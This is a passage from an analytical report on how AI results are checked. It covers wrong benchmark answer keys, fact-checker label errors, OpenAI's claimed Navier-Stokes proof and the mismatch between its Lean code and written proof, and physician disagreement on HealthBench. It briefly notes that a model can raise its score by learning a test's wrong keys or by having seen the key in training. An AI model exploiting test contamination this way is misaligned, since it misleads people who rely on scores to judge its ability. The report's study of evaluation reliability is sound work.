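Wrong answer keys also make models look overconfident. Phan and colleagues asked models to state their confidence and found large gaps between confidence and accuracy, which they interpreted as a failure to recognize uncertainty. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues corrected, the measure of this gap for GPT-5.2 fell from 63 to 28 after the correction. Apparently, some of the confident answers marked wrong on the original exam were right.

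The experts could settle questions much more easily in some subjects than in others. Among the questions that failed the first check, they judged 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology and medicine answers to be wrong, and most of the rest to be right. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they left between two-thirds and three-quarters of the answers undecided, partly because the team attempted repairs only in fields where it thought experts could reliably establish the correct answer. Still, a team of specialists couldn't say whether the key was right for several hundred questions on a widely used exam.

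### FrontierMath's corrections

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult math problems, most with answers that a program can compare with the key. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, even though one would expect mathematics to have the fewest wrong keys.

An automatic grader can't prevent errors in the answer key. It reliably checks whether an answer matches the key, but a person had to work out the key, and they can make a mistake on a problem that takes a specialist days. A formal proof avoids this because a program checks the reasoning itself.

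Corrections on this scale make it hard to compare scores over time. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, had 50 problems when it came out in July 2025, and the best model solved about 5% of them. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems. Most of that rise must be real progress, since corrections alone couldn't raise a score that much. But nobody could have measured the last part of the rise on the old version. If, for example, 20% of the original keys had been wrong, a model that solved every problem would have scored 80%, and observers might have concluded that progress had stalled.

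### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The formula assumes that the model never repeats the key's mistake. This fails when the author and the model learned the same error from the same sources, or when the model saw the test's key during training. If the model repeats a share *r* of the wrong keys, the formula becomes

*e* × (1 − *r*) / (*e* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*) × *m*)

If 5% of the keys are wrong and the model has a 5% error rate, the key is at fault in 51% of mismatches when the model repeats none of the key's mistakes (*r* = 0), but in only 34% when it repeats half of them. Repeated mistakes are marked correct, so a model can raise its score by learning a test's errors. On HLE questions that later needed correction, models matched between 8% and 20% of the keys. Not all of these matches were repeated mistakes, because some of the questions were badly worded but had a correct answer.

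The formula also assumes that every question has one right answer. A badly worded question may have two defensible answers or none, in which case a mismatch between the AI's answer and the key is not a mistake by either. Wrong keys may also be more common on the hardest questions, where models make the most errors. A single average can mislead in that case, so one should apply the formula to easy and hard questions separately.

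Even where the assumptions hold, the formula describes mismatches only as a group. If half of them come from errors in the answer key, someone still has to recheck a particular question to find out whether the key or the AI is wrong.

### Mismatches between a fact-checker and human labels

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built DeepFact-Eval, an AI system that checks claims by searching for and reading relevant documents. They ran it on three existing collections of claims that people had labelled true or false, then had people re-examine mismatches between the system's verdicts and the labels.

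| Collection | Claims | Mismatches | Result of the second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factcheck-Bench | 200 | 36 | 32 probably due to faulty labels or unclear claims |
| SciFact | 188 | 29 | 12 labels lacked support in their own evidence. For the other 17, experts preferred the system's view on 4 and the label on 6, and couldn't decide on 7 |
| ExpertQA | 200 | 90 | 14 weren't factual claims. In a sample of 30 others, experts sided with the system on 28 |

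Some of the labels were clearly wrong. Factcheck-Bench had labelled as false the claim that computing with an abacus doesn't need much energy. SciFact had labelled as supported the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, but the study it relied on found only that common variants of the gene showed no convincing link. A rare variant is known to raise the risk.

The Factcheck-Bench result seems to strongly support the formula. If the 32 labels were all wrong, 16% of the labels in the sample were faulty and the system erred on only 4 of the other 168 claims. For a system that accurate, most mismatches should come from errors in the labels.

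However, 32 is probably too high as a count of wrong labels, because it includes claims too vague or subjective to have a correct label, such as the claim that China's Olympic success has been "remarkable" since the 1980s. Huang and colleagues estimate the system's corrected accuracy on Factcheck-Bench at 93%, which implies that the label was wrong in about 22 of the 36 mismatches, or 61% rather than 89%. They also did the re-examination themselves. Although they hid the labels and the system's verdicts while judging, Factcheck-Bench gives no reasons for its labels that an outsider could compare with theirs. SciFact does include evidence, and the corresponding estimate there is about two-thirds.

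Even by the lower figures, most of the errors recorded for a good fact-checker weren't clearly errors. The figures don't test the formula's exact numbers, because that would require results from several systems of different strength on the same claims.

Huang and colleagues also tested the people who produce such labels. They recruited PhD-level specialists to check reports that AI systems had written in answer to the specialists' own research questions. The reports included 143 claims with known answers, and the researchers had inserted an error into 120 of them. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the 143 claims correctly.

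Most of their mistakes were probably false acceptances. They misjudged about 56 of the 143 claims, and only 23 claims were sound, so they must have accepted at least 33 with a planted error. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. The test was demanding because the reports were long and a single claim could take hours to check, but people now read AI-written research under the same conditions.

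The specialists became much more accurate when they judged an AI system's verdict and reasons against their own. Their accuracy rose to 80.4% after the first such round and to 90.9% after the third, as the systems improved.

| Before the first round | Share of claims | Specialist right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist wrong, AI right | 28% | 80% |
| Specialist right, AI wrong | 16% | 83% |
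| Both right | 45% | 100% |
| Both wrong | 11% | 0% |

The specialists usually kept their own verdict when it was right, so they weren't simply deferring to the AI. But when a specialist and the AI had both made a mistake, the discussion never uncovered it. The specialists also saw the same claims in every round, so some of the improvement may come from rechecking them. Comparing the specialists with a group that rechecked its work without AI help would have shown how much.

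### One chemist's answer and the majority of eight

Most answer keys rest on the judgment of one or two people. Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026) collected enough answers in *ChemExplain* to show how much a larger group helps. Their test has 1,180 multiple-choice chemistry questions, each of which shows a molecule or reaction and asks which visible feature best explains an observed effect. An AI system wrote the questions, but the correct explanations came from peer-reviewed papers.

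Eight chemists each answered 600 of the questions without seeing the papers. Individually, they matched the answer key on an average of 73.3% of the questions, with scores from 68.3% to 80.0%. But at least five of the eight chose the key's answer on 94.0% of the questions, and the key's answer was the most popular choice on 99.7%.

Combining votes improves accuracy even when nobody knows more than anyone else, but the chemists did better than this effect alone predicts.

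| Chemists who chose the keyed answer | Expected if all were equally good and independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8% | 8% |
| 7 | 24% | 17% |
| 6 | 31% | 35% |
| 5 | 23% | 34% |
| 4 or fewer | 14% | 6% |

If the eight chemists were equally good and independent, at least five would choose the key's answer on 86% of the questions. The observed share was higher, probably because chemists specialize. One of them, an expert in organic and medicinal chemistry, noted which questions lay within his field. He matched the key on 94.1% of those and 42.3% of the others. If every question fell within the field of five of the eight chemists, and all eight had his two success rates, at least five would choose the key's answer on about 94% of the questions, almost exactly the observed share. This explanation relies on one chemist's account of his own expertise, and he may have been more likely to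 call a question outside his field if he found it hard.

Nevertheless, the distribution of votes implies that two of the eight chemists judging the same keyed answer would disagree about whether to accept it about 41% of the time. Individuals can therefore disagree often even when the majority is nearly always right. Someone who saw only two of the chemists' verdicts might conclude that the questions had no clear answers.

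These votes also help show whether the AI or the key is wrong when they differ. GPT-5.4 matched the key on 76.7% of the 600 questions, which left 140 mismatches. On 125 of them, at least five chemists had chosen the keyed answer, so these were probably the model's errors. Even if the key were wrong on all 15 questions without such a majority, that would be only 11% of the mismatches. This is the opposite of the result for Factcheck-Bench, mainly because ChemExplain seems to have very few wrong keys. Chen and colleagues took its answers from published evidence and didn't filter for questions that models failed.

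If a single chemist had written the key instead, about 27% of its answers would have been wrong. By the formula, those errors would have accounted for around 61% of GPT-5.4's mismatches, making the test almost useless for judging this model. With the majority's answers as the key, errors in the key would account for at most about 22% of the mismatches.

Adding experts helps only if they know the subject and judge independently. In a trial run for *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues found that a second annotator from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. Experts in the right specialty are scarce, and the AI may know more than a chemist from another branch of chemistry. On the questions that the organic chemist placed outside his field, GPT-5.4 matched the key 84.6% of the time, twice his own rate. Within his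 field, he matched it 94.1% of the time and GPT-5.4 70.6%.

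## OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. There was no known answer to check the result against. Within two weeks few mathematicians doubted it, though hardly any claimed to understand the proof. They still disagree about whether OpenAI solved the version that matters and how valuable the solution is.

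### Whether a fluid can reach infinite speed

The Navier-Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and meteorologists use them to forecast the weather. For a fluid that can't be compressed, the main equation is

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²*u* + *f*

where *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity and *f* is any outside force, such as stirring. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The term (*u* · ∇)*u* contains the velocity twice, so the motion feeds back on itself and small swirls can grow stronger. Viscosity works against this by evening out differences in speed between neighbouring parts of the fluid.

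Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can develop a blowup, or singularity, in which its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Real water can't do this, so a blowup would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions always exist in a weaker, generalized sense, but he couldn't show that they stay smooth. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that mathematicians settled the two-dimensional version decades ago, but in three dimensions the main quantity they can control is the fluid's total energy, which isn't enough to settle the question.

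A rough calculation shows why. A whirl of radius *r* and speed *v* has an energy roughly proportional to *v*²*r*³. If its radius halves and its speed doubles, its energy halves. So a whirl could keep shrinking and speeding up forever without needing more energy than it started with.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. The official description, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton, lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them qualifies for the prize.

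| Statement | What one has to prove | Fluid | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Smooth flows always stay smooth | Fills infinite space | None |
| B | Smooth flows always stay smooth | Repeats periodically in space | None |
| C | A smooth flow can break down | Fills infinite space | Allowed |
| D | A smooth flow can break down | Repeats periodically in space | Allowed |

A and C aren't exact opposites, because C allows a force and A doesn't. Both would be true if every smooth flow stayed smooth without a force but some force could make one stop being smooth. Smithsonian Magazine (2026) is therefore nearly right to describe the problem as a yes-or-no question.

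### What OpenAI claimed

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its system proved statements C and D. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach infinite speed in a finite time while its energy stays finite.

OpenAI started work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It used an unreleased model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and ran many copies of it as agents that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups of agents tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down. OpenAI also gave the system easier problems. About 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which are the Navier-Stokes equations without viscosity, and found a flow that breaks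 down. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier-Stokes, showed them the Euler result, and passed the most useful ideas between groups.

The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents running at once. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean, a language for formal proofs. The agents working on Navier-Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the cost at $6 million to $10 million, using OpenAI's public prices for its best available model. The written proof is 166 pages long.

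The proof relies on a specially constructed force, which is why some mathematicians aren't satisfied with it. If any force were allowed, it would be easy to make the equations blow up, because one could pick a flow whose speed becomes infinite and use the equation to calculate the force *f* that produces it. Normally that force becomes infinite too, which the problem doesn't allow. The hard part is finding a flow whose acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms all grow without limit but cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches until it resembles a strand of spaghetti.

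Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, developed the strategy of using the force this way. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had already used it with AI help to find a blowup in the Euler equations. Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of exploiting word of their progress, which the company denies.

### How expert opinion changed

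Just before OpenAI's announcement, experts disagreed about whether Buckmaster and Alpöge's methods could be extended to Navier-Stokes. RMF24's *AI pomogła zbliżyć się do rozwiązania słynnego problemu matematycznego*, a Polish report on their results, relays two opinions from New Scientist. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, saw no fundamental obstacle. Camilla Nobili of the University of Surrey thought that repeating the same techniques wouldn't be enough, because viscosity smooths the flow.

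On 8 September the main doubt was whether there was a proof to examine. Stan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that OpenAI had described its result to reporters on a call but had not published it, while Buckmaster and Alpöge had released Lean code that anyone could check. OpenAI's announcement of the same date offers both the written proof and the Lean version, which answers this objection.

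Other early reactions were cautious but not sceptical. Córdoba told Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, that the result would be a big surprise "if it's done". Howlett thought the Lean check all but guaranteed the proof was correct. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence, but discussed how important the result would be if it survived further scrutiny. Two days later, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the announcement a milestone and said the problem "may finally have been resolved". On 11 September, the Clay Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised a "deliberately unhurried" review, according to Hindustan Times.

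By 22 September, when NPR published its report, the debate had shifted from whether the proof was correct to whether it was useful. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the Lean code compiled as expected and that mathematicians seemed to agree the proof was correct, but he thought that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much".

In October and November, no one reported an error that would overturn the result, although a team led from Cambridge found that the Lean code and the written proof don't match. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a blowup with no outside force. If they are right, their result is stronger than OpenAI's but doesn't contradict it.

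Hindustan Times reports that Clay won't consider a solution until at least two years after an approved publication has printed it, and only if mathematicians generally accept it by then. Even if a journal had published the proof on the day OpenAI released it, Clay wouldn't consider it before September 2028. Port, in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, a commentary for Estonia's public broadcaster written after 20 November, notes that Clay hasn't offered the prize for this result. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim it. HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*, a Japanese news summary, reports that Clay now lists the problem as "active" instead of "unsolved", but this needs confirmation because the summary credits a different proof to the wrong mathematician.

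### What Lean checks

Mathematicians trust Lean, so they accepted a proof that few of them could follow. To use Lean, someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as computer code. A small part of the software, called the kernel, then rejects the proof unless every step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. A finished proof mustn't add axioms of its own or contain the keyword "sorry", which lets an author skip a step temporarily.

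As a result, the validity of the steps hardly depends on the AI's reliability. An AI system may try thousands of faulty arguments, but Lean accepts only valid ones. The kernel is also software and could have a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and that different versions are unlikely to share a bug.

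Lean can therefore check that a theorem follows from the axioms. But it checks only the theorem that someone typed in, and people must still judge whether that is the theorem they care about.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example of how a valid Lean proof can differ in meaning from the text it translates. Suppose a textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution in natural numbers, then defines *r* as 1/(*n* + 1) and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is correct, but there is no such *n*, because *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 is always a solution. Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation therefore sets *n* to 0 and *r* to 1, and Lean accepts the proof even though it concerns a number that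 the textbook never defined.

Such mistakes also happen in large projects. In spring 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, one of several Lean users who examined the results. Meta had reported translating 56% of the target statements in one book, but McCarthy couldn't find a single translation there without a fatal error. Meta had mostly used other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

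### Whether the formal theorem matches the prize problem

To check whether the Lean theorem matches the prize problem, a person needs to read only the theorem and the definitions it depends on, which are usually much shorter than the proof. For a blowup theorem, for example, they would check that the code has the right equations, that the force is smooth in the sense Fefferman requires, and that the energy stays finite.

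Experts have done this publicly for other AI proofs. Alpöge also announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He released 17 million lines of Lean code but no conventional paper. The next day, the organization that develops Lean and another that supports its shared mathematics library certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes how five physicists confirmed that OpenAI's Lean code for part of the Yang-Mills problem, on the mathematics behind particle physics, matched the official question. The physicists said they did "not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

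The evidence for Navier-Stokes is less formal but still good. Bastounis and colleagues, who have criticized OpenAI's proof in more detail than anyone else quoted here, write that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They had every reason to point out a mismatch in the theorem itself, but their examples concern intermediate steps. Clay's review will have to settle whether the theorem meets Clay's conditions exactly.

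### Differences between the written proof and the Lean proof

Bastounis and colleagues showed in early October that the Lean code can't be assumed to be a translation of the 166 pages, and that the pages could be wrong even if the code is right.

They start with a simple case. Let

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

and suppose someone wants to prove that *p*(*x*) is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The statement is true, because *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead, which is −1 at *x* = 0, where *p* is actually 1. They asked for the argument in Lean. The model returned a correct proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that the translation had compiled might have concluded that the faulty proof was sound.

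This happens because an AI system writing a formal proof revises its code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, not whether it follows the original argument. If the original argument contains a mistake, the system can succeed only by finding a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's paper with its code and described two differences. One concerns an operation *N*⁻¹ that reverses a kind of differentiation. To control *m* derivatives of the result, the written proof needs *m* + 4 derivatives of the original function *F*, while the Lean code needs *m* + 5:

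written proof: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

where the subscript is the number of derivatives that each measure of size takes into account. The written bound is stronger because it assumes less about *F*, so the Lean code doesn't prove it.

The written bound may well be correct anyway. Its argument splits *F* into waves and adds up their contributions, which shrink like 1/*k*³ as the frequency *k* rises. In two dimensions, the number of waves near frequency *k* grows in proportion to *k*, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/*k*², which is finite. The Lean code uses a faster-shrinking series, which requires the extra derivative. A specialist can check the written step by hand, but the Lean code doesn't verify it.

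The other, larger difference is in the part of the proof that shows two solutions of the same problem must be identical. This part bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region. The written bound depends only on the size of the difference between the two solutions' velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and one can't derive the written bound from it. The Lean code uses a substantially different argument and avoids a theorem that the written proof cites.

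Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the written proof is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Anders Hansen, one of the three, judges that the code contains a genuine solution different from the one in the paper. OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has confirmed the theorem, but the 166-page written proof still needs ordinary review.

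The three also claim more generally that no AI system can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. They prove that no computer program can always decide whether a definition like the one of *n* refers to anything. But this result is about all possible texts, and people can still compare a particular paper with a particular piece of code, as the three did with help from GPT-6 Astra. The practical obstacle is length, and they describe the comparison as delicate and very time-consuming. They reported only two examples.

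### Whether the version with a force is the one that matters

On 21 September, a Scientific American headline read, "Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?" *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that many mathematicians regard the version of the problem without an outside force as the real one.

OpenAI's answer is that Clay's official statement allows the force, so anyone who judges the result by the published rules should accept a valid proof of C. The critics can reply that the rules don't fully express what mathematicians wanted to know, which is whether a fluid can break down through its own motion. OpenAI's proof leaves this open, and statement A, which says that flows without an external force stay smooth, could still be true.

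This disagreement would remain even if everyone checked every line of the proof. Two experts who accept the same theorem may still disagree about whether AI has solved the Navier-Stokes problem. A survey that asked only whether OpenAI's answer was correct would make them appear to disagree about mathematics, when they disagree only about what the question meant.

Buckmaster and Alpöge's 79-page paper of 20 November may remove the difficulty. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls their result stronger than OpenAI's. A blowup without a force would also count under Clay's rules, since a force of zero is smooth, and it would refute the corresponding claim that undisturbed flows always stay smooth. As of late November, nobody outside the team had checked the proof, and nobody could check it fully because the team hadn't released a file of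 numerical data needed to check a key step.

### Whether anyone understands it

Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) points out that for most of the history of mathematics, convincing people that a result was true meant explaining why it was true. A reader could check a proof only by following it. Lean can check a proof without a reader having to follow it.

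Mathematicians who looked at OpenAI's paper found it close to unreadable. Gómez-Serrano told NPR that it doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones or explain how its ideas connect. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Buckmaster called it "a terribly written paper", though he is a competitor and admits his own rushed, AI-influenced papers aren't well written either.

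Few people wanted an answer to the Navier-Stokes problem for its own sake. Buckmaster thinks deeper insight into the equations could give mathematicians new tools for complicated flows and lead to better models of turbulence and lift. Knowing only that solutions can blow up does neither. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that 25 Fields medallists, including Maynard and Tao, published a letter on 11 September that described solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026) quotes Tao as writing that the problem was solved "at the cost of lessons learned".

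Difficult proofs often take years to digest, so two weeks may have been far too early to decide that mathematicians could learn nothing from this one. Gómez-Serrano himself believes it could advance the field after serious rewriting. Specialists also already know the general strategy, which came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. But people now have to do the explaining that authors usually do before they publish. The mismatch between the paper and the Lean code makes this harder, because a reader who gets stuck on a step in the paper can't always look up the same step in the code.

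On 21 September, OpenAI announced an independent group of mathematicians to help review and explain its results, but the group has no say in how fast the company pursues new ones. At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, many mathematicians still criticized AI companies for releasing nearly impenetrable papers and withholding details. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, argued there that the companies were doing only one part of the job.

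### AI proofs without a formal check

Experts might have argued for much longer about whether OpenAI's proof was correct if it had come without Lean code. An exercise called First Proof gives some idea of what happens when AI proofs don't include such code. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians published ten questions from their own unpublished research, invited people to try AI systems on them, and kept the answers encrypted for about a week.

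OpenAI initially believed that six of its model's ten attempts were probably correct. After the organizers released their commentary and other mathematicians examined the attempts, OpenAI decided that one of the six was wrong. Google DeepMind asked experts to judge the answers of its system Aletheia. A majority judged six correct, but the experts disagreed about one of those six.

These proofs were much shorter than the Navier-Stokes proof, and the organizers already had their own proofs to compare them with. Even so, OpenAI changed its mind about one of the six answers it had been most confident in. Six answers are too few to estimate an error rate, but the reversal shows why an early favourable verdict on a proof deserves less trust when Lean hasn't checked the proof.

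Formal proofs also help when there are many results to check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by the unreleased model behind its Navier-Stokes proof. Many, but not all, came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web, a technology news site. One of the 722 is a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, for a special class of geometric objects.

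If two referees each spent 40 hours on every manuscript, reviewing all 722 would take almost 58,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work for one person. Specialists would have to do most of that work, and some fields have only a handful of them. When a manuscript has a Lean proof, they can start by checking the theorem and its definitions, then decide whether the written argument is worth reading. Otherwise, they have to find any mistakes themselves. Experts will probably reach firm verdicts on the formalized results much sooner, even if the same model wrote all the proofs to the same standard.

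### The Kepler conjecture

An earlier proof was also too large for mathematicians to referee. In 1611, Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, which he had completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 250 pages of text and a large body of computer programs and data.

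The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, assigned twelve referees. After several years, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but couldn't certify all the computer calculations. They had found no fatal mistake but had run out of energy to keep looking. The journal published the proof in 2005.

Hales wasn't satisfied with 99%, and in 2003 he started a project to write a formal proof. He and his collaborators finished it in 2014, using two programs similar to Lean. This resolved the doubt that the referees had been unable to remove.

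Hales and his colleagues understood the main ideas of their proof long before a computer confirmed the details, and formalizing it took them about 11 years. OpenAI, by contrast, had a formal Navier-Stokes proof after 17 hours, while experts were still struggling with the written one weeks later. But the two cases are alike in one respect. Hales reorganized his argument to make it easier to formalize, so the computers confirmed Kepler's conjecture through a different proof from the one the twelve referees had read.

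## Answers that only expert judgment can grade

Experts have to grade answers such as treatment plans, because no program can check them the way Lean checks a proof. The experts often disagree, whether the answer comes from a person or an AI system. An AI system's score on such answers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the experts agree.

### Physicians grading medical answers

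HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well AI systems answer health questions. Physicians read a conversation and an AI response, then decide whether the response meets a criterion, such as urging the user to seek emergency care when the symptoms call for it. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. They found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, where each case is one criterion applied to one response.

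The physicians passed 77% of the responses they judged, and pairs of them agreed 77.5% of the time. Two people who each passed 77% at random would agree 65% of the time, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only about 0.36. If every case had a single correct verdict, one physician in each disagreement would be wrong, so at least 11% of the verdicts would be wrong.

Physicians disagree about patients too. In earlier research that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists agreed on 75% of breast biopsies, but on only 48% of those with atypia, in which cells look abnormal but aren't cancerous. Trials of the American psychiatric manual found a kappa of 0.28 for major depression.

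AI systems that grade HealthBench responses agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. On a measure that weights passes and failures equally, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 as a grader, while physicians scored 0.57 to 0.73 against each other, depending on the topic. A better grader might not score much higher, because when two physicians contradict each other, it can't agree with both.

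Little of the disagreement came from unusually strict or lenient physicians. Physician identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Medical specialty also made little difference. Physicians disagreed on 21% of family medicine cases and 24% of emergency medicine cases.

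Missing information mattered more. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing information or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed no more often when medicine had no clear answer than when it did, perhaps because they can agree that a response should describe the evidence as unsettled. They disagreed twice as often when the user's message was incomplete or unclear.

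Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, which makes missing information sound less important than it is. If the disagreement rate in the bottom row fell to 13.2%, the total number of disagreements in the table would fall by about 31%. Both figures can be right because missing information raises the average rate without showing which particular cases will divide physicians. Nothing else predicted those cases well either, and a model that used the meaning of the text did no better than chance.

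Disagreement also seems to depend on the quality of the response. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad responses and disagree on those in between. The evidence is stronger for good responses. Physicians disagreed on 1.9% of cases in the group with the highest pass rates, but on 38.5% in the group with pass rates below one half. Part of this pattern is automatic, because a response that nearly everyone passes can't have caused much disagreement. When the researchers measured quality without using the case in question, the relationship remained but was much weaker.

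### Why even experts can't score 100%

Suppose 70% of physicians would choose treatment A for a patient and 30% would choose treatment B. Even a perfect reasoner would disagree with at least 30% of them.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, work out what this does to test scores. They assume that the test counts the majority's answer as correct and that an expert who takes the test answers like a random member of the same profession. Then

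expected accuracy = share of experts who choose the majority's answer

A typical physician should score 70% on questions that divide the profession 70 to 30, however skilled the profession is. On 100 questions that divide it 60 to 40, a typical physician has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80 or more.

This limits a typical expert's score, but not necessarily an AI system's. The table shows how different test-takers would score on questions with a 70 to 30 split.

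| Test-taker | Matches the majority | Matches a randomly chosen physician |
|---|---|---|
| AI system that always predicts the majority's answer | 100% | 70% |
| Typical physician | 70% | 58% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% |
| Perfect reasoner, if the minority is right | 0% | 30% |

An AI system trained to predict majority opinion would outscore nearly every physician on this test without being any better at medicine. A system more accurate than the majority would fail, because the test would mark its correct answers wrong whenever they differed from the majority's.

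In practice, the majority comes from a small panel, which adds noise. If a test-maker asks five randomly chosen physicians, treatment A will win the vote only about 84% of the time, so even a system that always predicts the profession's majority would score about 84%. Most HealthBench cases have only two graders. When they disagree, there is no majority, and a coin toss will always match one of them.

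Elangovan and colleagues tested their formula on a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had set the reference answers for 500 X-rays by majority vote, and three others had been tested against those answers. When the five were unanimous, the other three matched the reference answer 95% of the time. When the five had split three to two, the others matched it 63% of the time, close to the 60% the formula predicts.

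Disputed cases can also hide an AI system's weaknesses. One question was whether an X-ray showed a medical device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. Elangovan and colleagues scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of real findings a reader catches with the share of reported findings that are real. Where the reference panel was unanimous, radiologists scored 0.98 and leading AI models scored more than 0.22 lower. Where the panel split three to two, radiologists scored 0.72 and the models averaged 0.76.

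Averaging over all the X-rays would obscure this difference. Elangovan and colleagues point to earlier studies that reported expert-level performance on the same collection because a model scored 0.60 and radiologists 0.62. They recommend reporting results separately for questions on which experts agree and questions on which they don't.

Rare conditions make the problem worse. Suppose the majority finds a certain disease in 100 of 10,000 X-rays. A radiologist who agrees with the majority on 90% of each group will report the disease in 90 of those 100 X-rays, but also in 990 of the other 9,900. Only about 8% of the radiologist's positive findings will match the majority's, even though 90% of all the radiologist's verdicts do.

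The formula doesn't show why experts disagree. Four radiologists in ten may differ from the rest because the image is unclear or because they overlooked the same faint line. The test scores would be the same in both cases, but better training could fix only the oversight.

### Fact-checkers grading news claims

Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) found in *NewsBench* that news claims are no easier to grade than medical advice, even though evidence for or against the claims is often public. They work with Forum AI, which has journalists, policy specialists and intelligence professionals write standards for judging AI answers about politics. Other experts then apply the standards independently.

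| What the experts judged | Krippendorff's alpha |
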